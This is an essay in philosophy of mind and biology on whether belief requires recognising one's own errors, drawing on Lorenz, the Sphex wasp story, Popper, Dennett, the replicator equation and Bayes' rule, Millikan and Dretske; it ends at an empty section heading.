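# Beliefs, instincts and learned dispositions: does believing require being able to recognise one's own error?

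## The question and its terms

To believe something is, roughly, to take it to be true. Most beliefs are ordinary (that one has a head, that the mug is on the desk), and people use beliefs to explain one another's actions all the time. In an example from *Belief* (Mandelbaum and Ballarini, 2025), Sydney walks to the fridge because she wants a beer and thinks there is one inside. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about which other creatures have beliefs, and about what separates a belief from an instinct or a habit. The American philosopher Donald Davidson gave one influential answer, that a creature has beliefs only if it understands that beliefs can be false.

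A frog snaps at a pellet tossed past it just as it would snap at a fly. A rat that has pressed a lever for food many hundreds of times keeps pressing out of habit, even after it has eaten its fill. A woman reaches into her pocket for a coin, finds the pocket empty, and realises that she was wrong. Natural selection shaped the frog's snap and conditioning shaped the rat's press, and neither process required the animal to think about its own state of mind, as the woman does when she realises her mistake. The question is whether thinking this way makes her a different kind of creature, one that has beliefs and is not merely well adjusted, or whether it is a further ability added to something she shares with the rat and perhaps the frog.

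On a working definition loose enough for most parties to the dispute, a belief is a state that represents something as being so, can be false, and guides action and inference together with other states. The other states matter because a belief does little alone. Someone who believes it will rain takes an umbrella only if she also believes that umbrellas keep off water and would rather stay dry. The *content* of a state is what it represents as being so. The content of the woman's belief was that there was a coin in her pocket, and she might have hoped or doubted the same thing. *Misrepresentation* occurs when a state represents something as so and it is not.

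A *disposition* is a tendency to respond in a certain way in certain circumstances. Salt has the disposition to dissolve in water even while it is dry. A *learned disposition* is one that an individual acquires through its own experience. The term leaves open whether the disposition is a belief.

### Instinct, and why biologists distrust the word

An *instinct* is a species-typical pattern of behaviour that develops without the individual learning it from its own successes and failures. When an egg rolls out of a greylag goose's nest, she hooks her bill over the egg and draws it back in, and every greylag does this in much the same way. Browne, in *Konrad Lorenz on Instinct and Phylogenetic Information*, quotes Darwin's summary of how observers of animals already used the word. They called an action instinctive when an animal, especially a very young one, performed it without experience,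 in the same way as many others, and without knowing its purpose.

Many biologists are wary of the contrast between instinct and learning, largely because of a dispute in the 1950s and 1960s. Konrad Lorenz, an Austrian founder of ethology (the evolutionary study of animal behaviour), relied on the deprivation experiment. The experimenter raises a songbird from the egg without letting it hear its own species. If the bird sings the typical song the following spring, Lorenz would conclude that the song is innate. The American psychologist Daniel Lehrman objected in 1953 that the experiment shows only that the bird did not need whatever the experimenter had withheld. Other influences remained, and some are hard to guess. Lehrman cited the psychologist Zing-Yang Kuo's proposal that newly hatched chicks peck as they do because the embryo's heartbeat had made its head bob inside the egg.

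In 1965 Lorenz conceded that no piece of behaviour, taken whole, is innate, since everything in an animal develops through exchange with its surroundings. He kept a narrower claim about why behaviour suits its environment, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* (2009) illustrates with calluses. A woman has calluses where her hands rub, and they reflect her own past. An ostrich hatches with calluses already in the right places, and Lorenz thought that such a fit must come from selection among its ancestors. Browne points out that Kuo's account of pecking makes its usefulness to the chick only a happy coincidence, which Lorenz found incredible.

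Later writers tried to make innateness a matter of degree, so that a trait is more innate the less its development varies with the environment. This helps, but there is no single scale. The song of the male brown-headed cowbird depends rather little on what other males sing and a good deal on how females respond to it, while the songs of most sparrows depend more on what other males sing. So anyone who calls one song "more innate" than another has to say which influence they mean.

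The notion of instinct can still be useful despite these objections. Dhein, in *In Defense of Instinct Concepts*, argues that Lehrman's complaint about neglected development applies to research into how behaviour develops, but much less to research into, for example, the nerve circuits behind an adult toad's tongue strike. The definition above also withstands the complaint because it excludes only the individual's learning from its own successes and failures, and allows any other interaction between the animal and its surroundings.

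### Four relations to error

The frog, the rat and the woman all get something wrong in some sense, but the word "error" covers at least four different relations.

*Being in error* means failing to meet some standard of correctness, whether or not anything in the creature or system responds to the failure. A frog that swallows a pellet is in error if its snap is for catching food, even though the frog may feel no different afterwards.

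*Being corrected* means being changed or replaced, by training or selection, as a result of errors. When a lever stops delivering food, a rat will usually press it less and less, and so is corrected by experience. Selection can correct a lineage without changing any individual in it, because the animals that err leave fewer descendants. Correction by selection can be slow. Browne recounts a report by the biologist Ernst Mayr on sticklebacks in one stream system of the Olympic Peninsula, in the north-western United States, where the males' bellies changed from red to black about 8,000 years ago. Given a choice, females there still picked a red-bellied male five times out of six.

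*Registering an error* is having an internal signal that varies with the mismatch between what was expected and what happened. Someone going downstairs in the dark puts a foot down for a last step that is not there, and feels a jolt before she has thought anything about stairs. A bigger mismatch gives a bigger jolt.

*Recognising an error* is representing one's own earlier judgement as mistaken, as the woman does when she thinks "I was wrong, it isn't there." Her thought is a *metarepresentation*, a representation of a representation, because it is about another of her thoughts. This requires more than noticing that the pocket is empty. She could notice that, stop reaching, and look in her bag without ever considering what she had believed a moment before.

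The four do not always occur together. Natural selection corrects a lineage without any animal registering an error. The walker who feels the jolt on the stairs registers an error, but she may never think of it as a mistaken judgement. Recognition can also occur without correction. For example, a man who has moved his kitchen bin keeps dropping teabags in the old corner for a fortnight, even though he recognises his mistake each time.

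Most disputes in this subject depend on which of the four a writer means. Philosophers who say that a false belief is inherently defective are talking about being in error, and an animal can be in error without recognising it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) also reports a more demanding view, which it credits to Grace Helton and Carolina Flores, that a believer must be able to update its beliefs rationally. This is a strict requirement about correction, because the change must be a response to evidence and not just a shift in behaviour. Davidson's requirement concerns recognition. So someone who says that dogs have beliefs because dogs get things wrong, and someone who says they have none because dogs cannot grasp that they got things wrong, may agree on every fact about dogs and disagree about which relation to error belief requires.

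### Two accounts of belief

What belief requires depends in turn on what a belief is, and here there are two main camps.

On the representational account, a belief is an inner state that has content and is available to the creature for drawing inferences and working out how to get what it wants. Suppose a skater reads a sign saying that the ice is thin. She stores a representation with that content, and when she reaches the pond she retrieves it, combines it with her wish to stay dry, and keeps to the edge. Storing the representation is not enough for belief, since she could also store it as a supposition or a line from a story. Jerry Fodor, the best-known defender of this view, thought such representations are sentences in an inner language of thought. Others think some of them are more like maps.

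On the dispositional account, a belief is a pattern of dispositions to act, infer and feel, and whatever underlies the pattern is secondary. The classic version is in Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949), which gives the example of someone who believes the ice is thin. She tells herself and others so, objects when someone denies it, and draws conclusions from it. She also skates warily, shudders, pictures accidents and warns people off. For Ryle the belief is this whole propensity, whose parts "hang together on a common propositional hook" in that none of them can be described without mentioning thin ice. He grouped "believe" with words for motives and habits, and observed that beliefs can be inveterate and that people slip into them and give them up.

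Versions of this account that mention only outward behaviour have a problem, because people with the same belief behave differently if they want different things, and some beliefs barely show. A Muscovite who thought in 1937 that Stalin's purges were wrong, for example, had good reason to hide it. The American philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel therefore counts feelings and inferences as well as behaviour, so the Muscovite's silent disapproval is part of his believing. Schwitzgebel's *Superficialism About Belief* compares beliefs to personality traits. To be an extravert is to have an extravert's tendencies, whatever goes on in the brain to produce them. Similarly, to believe that plaid dungarees are hideous is to be disposed to refuse to wear them, to wince at the sight of them, and to think a little less of a friend's taste on seeing the friend in a pair. People act on these dispositions only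 if nothing interferes, and someone who wanted to spare the friend's feelings might praise the dungarees instead.

Each side has a serious objection to the other. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum argue that inner representations explain some psychological phenomena that dispositions do not. Appealing to dispositions can seem only to redescribe the behaviour that needed explaining. Schwitzgebel answers that a theory built on human cognitive machinery is a theory of humans, or perhaps mammals, and a poor basis for deciding whether a very different being has beliefs. In *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!* he adds that representationalists take on too many commitments about how the mind is built. Anyone who believes that there are eight planets also believes that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end, and nobody stores all of those beliefs separately. Representationalists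 reply that a person stores the one belief and can quickly derive the rest. That seems fair, although it means accepting that some beliefs have no stored representation of their own.

What is in dispute over the frog and the rat depends on the account of belief. A representationalist can ask whether the rat's press comes from an inner state with content, and whether that state could function as a belief if the rat cannot represent the state itself. For a dispositionalist, beliefs are dispositions, so asking whether something is a belief or a mere disposition is badly formed, and the useful question is which dispositions make up a belief. Dispositionalists usually include surprise at discovering that one was wrong, so some response to error is part of the pattern. But it is one disposition among many, and Schwitzgebel allows that a creature with only some of them may be an in-between case,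 in which the question of whether it believes has no yes-or-no answer.

The accounts can also disagree about whether a creature's history matters. Schwitzgebel holds that how a creature acquired its dispositions makes no difference to whether it believes something, unless it needed that history to have them. Fred Dretske, a representationalist, thought that learning helps to make a state a belief, so he denied that bacteria that steer by built-in magnets have full beliefs. If Schwitzgebel is right, the fact that selection or conditioning produced a disposition counts neither for nor against its being part of a belief.

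### One word, perhaps several states

The two camps may also be partly describing different things. In *'Belief' and Belief*, Marcus compares the word "belief" with "healthy", which applies to animals, diets and complexions in connected but different senses. If a woman fires a gun because she "believed" it was empty, she may have been certain and wrong, or she may have thought it was probably empty and taken the chance. These are different states, and Marcus thinks only a rational creature can be in the second, since it involves knowing that one's evidence falls short.

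Marcus extends the point to animals. He says nearly everyone agrees that a dog's belief and a person's are both faulty if false, but people also understand that standard and can judge their own beliefs by it. In terms of the four relations, both can be in error, but only the person can recognise it. Marcus concludes that "belief" picks out different states in the two cases, and that a theory of human belief need not also fit dogs. One word can plainly cover several states, but it does not follow that understanding the standard turns a belief into another kind of state. The person's belief might be the same kind of state as the dog's, in a mind that can do more with it. Marcus considers this alternative and rejects it, and much of the argument about animals concerns whether he is right to.

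Schwitzgebel suspects that real belief involves conscious experience, and nobody knows how to tell whether a machine has any. He therefore suggests the term "belief*" for a system that has the right behavioural and inferential dispositions, whether or not it has experience. A language model, a program trained on text to produce more text, might believe* that Paris is the capital of France if it consistently said so when asked and relied on it when answering related questions. He would excuse people who forgot to pronounce the asterisk.

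Two questions remain. Does a creature that can recognise its own errors differ in kind from one that selection or conditioning merely corrects, or only in degree? And what follows for artificial learners? Engineers train a neural network by measuring how far its outputs fall from a target and adjusting its *weights*, the numbers that determine what it does, to shrink the gap. Training corrects the network a great many times, but this description leaves open whether the network also registers its errors, or recognises any of them.

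## Natural selection and instinct: correction without learning

Suppose that some geese retrieve eggs that roll out of the nest while others ignore them, and that goslings tend to take after their mothers. The geese that ignore stray eggs lose more of them, so natural selection corrects the flock over generations, and eventually there may be no such geese left. But a goose that ignores stray eggs in her first season keeps ignoring them and does not learn from losing them.

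Konrad Lorenz and the Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen studied egg-rolling in the greylag goose in the 1930s. If they took the egg away after the goose had begun to pull, she usually went on drawing her bill back to the nest with nothing under it. The small sideways movements that stop an egg from slipping away ceased, because they depend on the feel of the egg. The main pull, once begun, does not depend on that feedback. If the pull is for bringing in an egg, the goose is in error, but the error does not change the pull. Selection pressure to change this has been weak, since eggs seldom disappear on the way to the nest outside experiments.

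### The wasp that supposedly never learns

Philosophers more often illustrate blind instinct with a digger wasp of the genus *Sphex*. The female digs a burrow, paralyses a cricket with her sting and drags it to the entrance. She goes in to inspect the burrow, then comes out and pulls the cricket inside for her grubs to eat. In the familiar story, as the engineer Dean Wooldridge told it in 1963, an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside. She drags it back to the entrance and goes in to inspect again, and she does this every time the cricket is moved, on one occasion forty times in a row. The philosopher Daniel Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made the story famous, and Hofstadter coined "sphexish" for behaviour that looks intelligent but is mechanical.

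Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, found that the observations match the story poorly. The forty repetitions come from the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre, who published them in 1879. Fabre also reported that in a second colony, some distance away, wasps of the same species dragged the cricket straight in after two or three trials. Around 1900 the American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham tried the test on an American species, and their wasp skipped the inspection after four repetitions. Wooldridge left out the Peckhams' result, although the book from which he probably took the story gives it in the same paragraph as Fabre's.

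Later results are just as mixed. The Dutch ethologist Gerard Baerends could make a related wasp repeat the visit up to twenty times before she broke the cycle, while Walter Teschner, working with another species, got no more than three or four repetitions. In 1985 Jane Brockmann ran the most systematic test that Keijzer describes, moving the prey of 31 wasps up to fifteen times each. Twelve wasps repeated the visit all fifteen times, ten dragged the prey in before the end, five gave up looking for it, and four did not finish for other reasons. The visit may also have a use. Some of Teschner's wasps used it to turn round, so that they came out head first and could seize the caterpillar. Brockmann thought that repositioning the prey each time keeps it from jamming in the tunnel.

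A wasp that drops the inspection after four failures has changed her behaviour within minutes, which selection could never do to an individual. It is less clear that she has learned anything lasting. When the Peckhams tested their wasp again on later days, she needed four repetitions the second time and seven the last time, so practice had not made her quicker. In other matters these insects clearly use experience. Baerends found that a wasp looks into each of her nests in the morning, then brings caterpillars according to how many are left and how far the grub has grown. None of this shows that wasps understand what they are doing, but the goose that keeps pulling after the egg is gone is a clearer case of rigid instinct.

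### Popper's amoeba and Einstein

The philosopher of science Karl Popper thought that selection, animal learning and science all follow one procedure. In a 1972 radio talk, printed in *All Life is Problem Solving* (1999), he divided it into three stages: a problem, attempts to solve it, and the elimination of the attempts that fail. An amoeba in irritating surroundings tries different movements until one ends the irritation. A species in a changing climate produces mutants, many of which die. A physicist proposes theories, and experiments refute most of them. Popper stressed that there must be many attempts, since elimination can't produce a solution that isn't already among them.

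For Popper, the amoeba and Einstein differ at the third stage. The amoeba's expectation is part of the amoeba, which may perish if the expectation is wrong. Einstein puts his theory into words and equations, so that it exists outside him and he and others can examine it. He can then look for an observation that would refute it without being harmed if he finds one. As Popper put it, "In science we get our hypotheses to die for us." Ter Hark (2004), in *Popper, Otto Selz, and the Rise of Evolutionary Epistemology*, quotes another version, in which the amoeba dislikes erring while Einstein is intrigued by it.

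Popper was proud of one example, his friend the brain scientist John Eccles. Eccles had long argued that nerve cells pass on fast signals electrically, and he became very depressed as he realised that he would probably have to scrap the idea. Popper persuaded him that there was no disgrace in this, and that he should state the hypothesis precisely enough for an experiment to refute it. In 1951 Eccles and his colleagues began the recordings that did so, and he went straight on to work on the rival theory of chemical transmission. (Researchers later found that some connections between nerve cells are electrical after all.)

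Popper attributed this ability mostly to language. He thought that saying aloud that it will rain is a huge step beyond silently thinking so, because other people can dispute a spoken prediction and the speaker can consider it apart from her hopes and fears. In *Epistemology Without a Knowing Subject* he went further and claimed that a believer, animal or human, perishes with its false beliefs, whereas scientists try to let their theories die instead.

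That is too strong. The woman who finds her pocket empty survives her mistake about the coin, and recognises that her belief was false, without saying a word to anyone. She may still need to be the kind of creature that has a language. The rat whose lever has stopped delivering food also survives its mistake, and eventually presses less. Even the amoeba, as Popper describes it, abandons one movement for another and lives. He uses the amoeba as an example both of a creature that drops a failed response and of a creature that dies of one, but these are different ways of eliminating an error.

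### Dennett's four kinds of creature

Dennett separated these cases in a scheme he called the Tower of Generate-and-Test. On every floor, one process generates candidates and another weeds them out, but the floors differ in what the candidates are.

*Darwinian creatures* are the simplest kind of creature. Mutation and the reshuffling of genes produce a variety of organisms, each with its behaviour more or less fixed at birth. Selection acts on the whole organism, and one that fails dies or leaves no descendants.

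Dennett named the next kind *Skinnerian creatures*, after the American behaviourist B. F. Skinner. They try one action after another, and a built-in signal of reward or punishment makes them more likely to repeat whatever turned out well. Such a creature can discard a failed response and live to try another. Natural selection still has to supply the signal, because a creature with its signals wired backwards would keep repeating whatever harmed it and would not last long. Even with the right signals, an early mistake can be fatal. A rat can safely learn by trial and error that a lever no longer delivers food, but not that a drop is too far.

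*Popperian creatures* test some of their possible actions internally and discard the bad ones before performing them. To do this, they need information about the world in a form that tends to rule out actions that would have turned out badly. Dennett's example was a flight simulator, in which a pilot can crash without being hurt, but he warned against picturing the inner test as a miniature copy of the world. Pilots could also learn from a book that explained what happens in each emergency. The inner test can be crude, as when the thought of stepping out on a ledge brings on vertigo. Dennett did not think that only humans were Popperian creatures.

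The last kind, which includes Popper's Einstein, are *Gregorian creatures*, named after the British psychologist Richard Gregory. They test with tools that others have made, the most important of which are words. Someone planning to cross a desert can use a map, a table of distances and a friend's story about a dry well. She tests a plan or a claim in a form that other people can check, so if she discards it, they can discard it too, without repeating her mistake.

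Dennett called the scheme "outrageously oversimplified", and its floors do not correspond neatly to the different relations to error. A Darwinian creature need not register anything when it fails. A Skinnerian creature needs a signal that responds to good and bad outcomes, but the signal need not measure how far an outcome differed from what the creature expected. A Popperian creature that imagines a fall and stays put has avoided an error without recognising one, because it never judged that the jump was safe. Gregorian creatures provide the only clear case of recognition, as when a person writes down a claim and later crosses it out as false. The scheme leaves open whether a creature without language could do something similar.

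### The same arithmetic for selection and inference

Skinner regarded conditioning as an extension of natural selection, and Dennett agreed. There is also a mathematical reason to doubt that selection and learning differ in kind.

Biologists describe selection, in its simplest form, with the *replicator equation*. A population contains several types, and the *fitness* of a type is the average number of offspring that each of its members leaves. A type's share of the next generation, x′, is its present share x multiplied by its fitness f and divided by the average fitness of the population, f̄:

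x′ = x × f / f̄

*Bayes' rule* gives the probability that a reasoner should assign to a hypothesis H after seeing some evidence E. It is the earlier probability multiplied by the *likelihood*, which is how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, and divided by the overall probability of the evidence:

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E)

Harper (2009), in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic*, matched the terms of the replicator equation to those of Bayes' rule: population shares correspond to probabilities, fitness to likelihood, and average fitness to the overall probability of the evidence. Cosma Shalizi made the same observation independently in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (2009).

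An example shows how exact the match is. Half of a population is type A, with fitness 0.8, and half is type B, with fitness 0.2. (The population is shrinking, but only the shares matter here.) The average fitness is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, so A's share in the next generation is 0.5 × 0.8 / 0.5 = 0.8. The average fitness is then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so A's share in the following generation is 0.64 / 0.68, or about 0.94.

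Suppose a man has a bag of ten marbles. He knows that it holds either eight red and two blue or the reverse, and he thinks the two equally likely. When he draws a red marble, the probability that the bag is mostly red rises from 0.5 to 0.8. He puts the marble back and draws red again, and the probability rises to about 0.94. The calculation is the same as the one for A's share. If his third marble is blue, he should return to 0.8, as A's share would after one generation with the two fitnesses swapped.

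Some researchers conclude that evolution is a kind of learning. Luís Bettencourt and colleagues, in *Redefining Fitness* (2025), identify fitness with likelihood, so that a type does well to the extent that it is a good prediction of its environment. Iacovacci (2026), in *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference*, thinks this claims too much. Many things that grow in proportion to their size follow the replicator equation, and most of them involve no inference. If a woman keeps her savings in two accounts with different interest rates, the share of her money in each account obeys the equation, but nobody would call this learning. Harper also points out that Bayes' rule is only a special case of the replicator equation. A type's fitness can depend on how common the other types are, whereas the likelihood of a red marble does not depend on how probable the man thinks the other hypothesis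 is.

Iacovacci adds that the match holds only for selection without mutation in an infinitely large population. However, it seems to hold with mutation too if the reasoner allows for the possibility that the facts have changed. Suppose that 1 per cent of each type's offspring are born as the other type. After one generation A's share is then 0.794, whereas a plain Bayesian update gives 0.8. The man with the marbles should also arrive at 0.794 if he thinks there is a 1 per cent chance, after each draw, that somebody has swapped the bags. Statisticians call this adjustment the prediction step of a hidden Markov model, and Iacovacci credits *A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics* (2017) with connecting it to mutation.

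Nor does the equation apply only to populations. Shalizi notes that it also approximates reinforcement learning, in which one individual shifts towards the actions that have paid off. *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (2026) likewise treats the shares as a single agent's probabilities. So the arithmetic is no proof that selection and learning are the same thing, but it does mean that a difference in kind would have to lie somewhere else. (Whether training a neural network is selection or learning is a separate question.)

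### What difference remains

One possible difference between selection and learning is what changes. When B's share falls from 0.5 to 0.2, no B has turned into an A, whereas the man with the marbles has changed his own mind. This difference is real, but it depends on whether one looks at the whole or at its parts. If conditioning works by strengthening some of a rat's responses at the expense of others, then no single response learns anything, and the rat is like the flock, with its responses like the geese.

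Selection and learning may also differ in speed, but only by degree. Selection needs at least a generation for each step, and the female sticklebacks that still prefer red bellies show how slow it can be. Yet bacteria can evolve resistance to an antibiotic in days, while a tennis player may need months to get rid of a bad serve.

Goslings make the contrast even harder to maintain. They hatch ready to follow something, and if a person rears them for a few days, they come to prefer that person to other geese. Lorenz called this imprinting, and ter Hark describes how Popper treated it as a case of jumping to an unshakable conclusion. A gosling acquires its attachment from its own experience, far faster than selection could produce it. But it keeps the attachment whatever happens later, so on this point a gosling is harder to correct than its lineage.

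For belief, the most important difference is whether anything represents the failure. Selection removes the geese that ignore their eggs, and the survivors inherit a tendency to fetch eggs but no record that ignoring them failed. Mutation can therefore reintroduce the same failure indefinitely. In the example with 1 per cent mutation, about one individual in 75 is still a B however long selection continues. Iacovacci compares each mutant to a treated patient in a medical trial, with its parent as the untreated control. The comparison is apt up to a point, but natural selection has no counterpart to the person who reads the trial's results.

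Learning can leave a record of failure, but conditioning might only weaken a response and leave no trace of why. The woman with the empty pocket, by contrast, recognises her mistake. If recognising a mistake is what makes a creature a believer, the important distinction is between learners that recognise a failure and learners that only act differently after it.

### Millikan on function and content

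The American philosopher Ruth Millikan holds that biological function sets the standard by which a creature can be in error. The function of a heart is to pump blood because earlier hearts helped their owners survive by pumping blood, which explains why there are hearts now. A heart that has stopped still has that function but is failing to perform it. In *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, Millikan draws an analogy with the circuit diagram that comes with a clothes dryer. The diagram shows how the makers meant the dryer to work, and the owner needs it when the dryer no longer works that way. An animal's actual dispositions can likewise depart from what selection designed it to do.

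Millikan applies this to states inside the animal. When a fly crosses a frog's view, a signal in the frog's nervous system sets off the tongue. Signals of this kind helped the frog's ancestors only when there was food where the tongue landed, so on Millikan's theory the content of the signal is roughly that there is food there. If an experimenter tosses a pellet, the same signal occurs, but its content is false. The frog has misrepresented the pellet and may have no way of finding out, so it could keep snapping until it was full of pellets. The signal is false because of the history of frogs and what the pellet is made of, and the frog need not know about either.

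The theory also does not require such signals to be right most of the time. A rabbit that bolts at every rustle is usually fleeing from the wind. But bolting does it little harm and a fox could kill it, so its alarm can represent danger even if it is false nine times in ten. Keijzer lists Millikan among the philosophers who accepted the *Sphex* story, quoting her remark that the wasp seems not to understand the purpose of its own activity. The wasp was a shaky example, but the remark fits the theory well, which allows an activity to have a purpose that the animal does not grasp.

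Content of this sort is not yet belief. Millikan thinks that talk of rationality is not useful for behaviour as simple and inflexible as a frog's tongue-flick, and that calling it a reflex is less misleading. She observes that pulling in its head is a smart thing for a tortoise to do, although tortoises are not very smart. More rational animals respond differently to the same immediate scene depending on their wider situation.

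Jerry Fodor and others have objected that selection cannot settle what the frog's signal means. Nearly every small dark thing that moved past ancestral frogs was edible, so the signal's history fits "small dark moving thing" as well as it fits "food". If the signal means "small dark moving thing", a frog that snaps at a pellet has made no mistake. Millikan answers by looking at what the rest of the frog needed from the signal. A frog's stomach gets nourishment from a fly because the fly is food, and its size and colour do not help. She accepts that some vagueness about what selection selected for will remain, but thinks it is local and leaves most contents fairly definite.

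If lightning in a swamp assembled an exact duplicate of a living person, none of its states would have been selected for anything, so on Millikan's view it would have no beliefs. Schwitzgebel, for whom only present dispositions count, would disagree. Millikan replies with an analogy. Suppose the visible marks on a partly hidden scrap of paper match the streets around a friend's house in Stockholm. We would expect the hidden part to match the rest of the city only if we supposed that the marks had come from a map. Similarly, a few sensible actions give us reason to expect more only if selection, or something that selection designed, has made the creature sensible. This is a good argument that a creature's history is evidence of its dispositions. It is a weaker argument that history is part of having a belief, because anyone who had watched the duplicate manage its affairs for twenty years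 would have ample evidence of its dispositions even though it had no history of selection.

For Millikan, either learning or natural selection can give a state its function. Both learned and instinctive signals can therefore be false, even if the animal cannot discover the error. Fred Dretske, by contrast, held that learning is what turns a signal into a belief, so he did not count instinctive signals as beliefs.

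## Dretske's claim that learning turns a signal into a belief

Dretske came to this view through a puzzle about explanation. A man walks to the kitchen because he is thirsty and thinks there is a beer in the fridge. But his legs move because nerve impulses make his muscles contract, and a physiologist could in principle trace those impulses without mentioning beer. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske tried to show that what the man believes still helps to explain what he does. His solution depends on how an inner state comes to control behaviour. He thought that the state's content plays a part in this when an animal learns, but not when it acts on instinct.

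### Indication

The theory starts from *indication*, which holds wherever one thing depends reliably on another. Smoke indicates fire, and an unusually wide fifth ring in a tree stump indicates that the tree grew well in its fifth year, whether or not anybody looks. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, defined a closely related notion in terms of probability. A signal r carries the information that some thing s has a property F when

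P(s is F | r, k) = 1

Here k stands for what the receiver already knows, and the probability given k alone must be less than 1. A car's fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank only if, given the reading, there is no chance that the tank is empty.

Dretske had reasons for requiring a probability as high as 1. Suppose that 0.9 were enough. A signal might then make it 0.91 probable that a bird is a duck and 0.91 probable that it is female, but only 0.83 probable that it is both, so it would carry each piece of information but not the two together. Information could also be lost from one step to the next. If the sound a woman hears makes it 0.91 probable that her doorbell is ringing, and the ringing makes it 0.91 probable that someone is pressing the button, the sound may make it only 0.83 probable that someone is pressing the button, although each step met the standard.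 Finally, someone who draws a ball unseen from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones does not know that it is red, although the probability that it is red is 0.94.

Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, notes that the 1988 theory keeps this requirement, provided that certain background conditions hold steady. For example, a ringing doorbell indicates that somebody is at the door, a case that Stich (1990) takes from the book in *Building Belief*. It would not do so in a neighbourhood where animals regularly pushed the buttons.

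Indication alone is not representation, because a representation can be false and a signal can indicate only what is true. If a tank is empty, no reading on its gauge indicates that it contains petrol. Any signal also indicates many things at once. The sound of a doorbell indicates that the bell is ringing, that someone is pressing the button and that the wiring works, but a person who hears it may form only one of these beliefs.

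### Triggering and structuring causes

Dretske took behaviour to be a process in which an inner state, C, causes a bodily movement, M. If an experimenter lifts a rat's paw, the paw moves but the rat has not done anything. So someone who asks why an animal behaved as it did may want to know what started the process, or why C causes M and not some other movement.

A thermostat turns on the heater when the room falls below 68 degrees Fahrenheit. Dretske called the fall in temperature the *triggering cause*. It does not explain why the thermostat turns on the heater rather than the washing machine. The thermostat does so because somebody wired it to the heater, and this wiring is the *structuring cause*. In *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, Lockery and Stich (1989) describe a friend's garage door that opens by itself as the day warms up. A visitor could learn how a metal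 strip in the thermostat bends, closes a circuit and starts the motor, and still be puzzled about why anyone would wire a thermostat to a garage door. The reason might be to cool the house, let the dog out or play a joke.

In the case of the man and his beer, physiology describes how the process ran once something triggered it. Dretske thought the man's belief is part of the structuring explanation, which covers why he has inner states that lead to those movements. If so, the man and the physiologist are answering different questions and can both be right.

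### A bird learns to eat red pellets

Butlin's *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022) gives an example of how this could work without anyone to do the wiring. A bird's visual system enters a certain state whenever a red pellet is in view. At first this state has no special connection with eating. As the bird explores, it pecks at various things, including red pellets, which taste good. Gradually the visual state comes to cause pecking.

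Dretske called this *recruitment*. Learning recruits the state as a cause of pecking because it indicates red pellets. If the state had occurred just as often in front of gravel, pecking at those moments would have been rewarded less often, and the connection might never have formed. So the fact that the state indicates red pellets is part of why the bird now pecks when it does.

Recruitment also gives the state a function. An engineer puts a metal strip into a thermostat because the bend in the strip indicates the temperature, and from then on the strip has the function of indicating the temperature. Learning does for the bird what the engineer does for the thermostat. Once the visual state has the function of indicating red pellets, it represents them. Since it also controls what the bird does, Dretske counted it as a belief, or at least as a *proto-belief*, a simple forerunner of one.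 (He explained desire in a similar way. The bird's desire for the taste of pellets is its tendency to form such connections when what it does leads to that taste.)

Functions make error possible for Dretske, as they do for Millikan. If someone later drops a red glass bead in front of the bird, the visual state occurs and the bird pecks. The state does not indicate a red pellet, since there isn't one, but its function is still to indicate red pellets. So the bird has misrepresented the bead, and in Dretske's terms it has a false belief.

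None of this requires the bird to recognise an error or represent its own states. It need not even have made a mistake before, because rewards for pecking at pellets could establish the connection on their own. The theory requires so little of a learner that it may apply to sea slugs. Lockery and Stich compared it with research on *Aplysia*, a sea slug that pulls in its gill when something touches its siphon, a fleshy spout. Separate sensory neurons respond to touch on different parts of the siphon. When experimenters shocked the animal's tail while one of these neurons was active, that neuron's connection to the gill became stronger, but the connection from a neuron that was inactive during the shock did not. This selective strengthening matches Dretske's description of recruitment well, so a sea slug can have a proto-belief if recruitment is all that one requires.

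### Plants, thermostats and instincts

A thermostat has an inner state that indicates cold and turns on the heater, but Dretske did not think that it believes the room is cold. What the strip indicates mattered to the engineer, whose own beliefs and purposes explain the wiring, and nothing that the thermostat itself went through explains it. (In 1993 Dretske even concluded that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible, on the grounds that nothing artificial could be a product of learning.)

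Dretske's plant example was the scarlet gilia, whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Some state inside the plant must correlate with the season and cause the change. The plant developed this connection as it grew from seed, not by going through summers and doing better when it changed colour at the right time. It would have developed the same connection in a greenhouse where the state occurred in midwinter. Similarly, what the frog's signal indicates played no part in how the individual frog came to snap.

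Natural selection may well have favoured gilias that changed colour in summer. For Dretske, that explains why such plants exist, but not why any one of them behaves as it does. Similarly, if an inspector throws out every bent nail, that explains why all the nails in the box are straight, but each nail is straight because of the machine that made it.

The analogy is not perfect. Selection also determines which plants survive to reproduce, so this gilia has its wiring partly because the same wiring tracked the progress of summer in its ancestors. Butlin reports that Dennett made a similar objection in *Ways of Establishing Harmony* (1991). Dennett asked why learning has to establish the connection between surroundings, inner state and behaviour, since evolution or a designer could establish the same one. Many philosophers of biology would agree with Dennett, at least about representation. In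 *Teleosemantics*, for example, David Papineau treats representations as states whose biological function is to guide behaviour in ways that suit particular conditions.

One reply is that, without the learning requirement, plants and thermostats would count as agents whose thoughts govern what they do. Butlin finds this unsatisfying and suggests Dretske could add that an agent must be somewhat independent of the information that went into its original design. The bird meets this condition because it would have ended up pecking at blue pellets if those had tasted good and the red ones foul, whereas the gilia would have changed colour in summer regardless.

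This is a real difference, but it may not be what separates believers from everything else. If someone bred a gilia that could learn from experience in which month to change colour, it would seem to meet Dretske's conditions, yet few people would be much more inclined to say that it had beliefs. The plant seems to lack other states for the learned one to combine with, and learning a single connection would not supply them.

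### One belief, many kinds of behaviour

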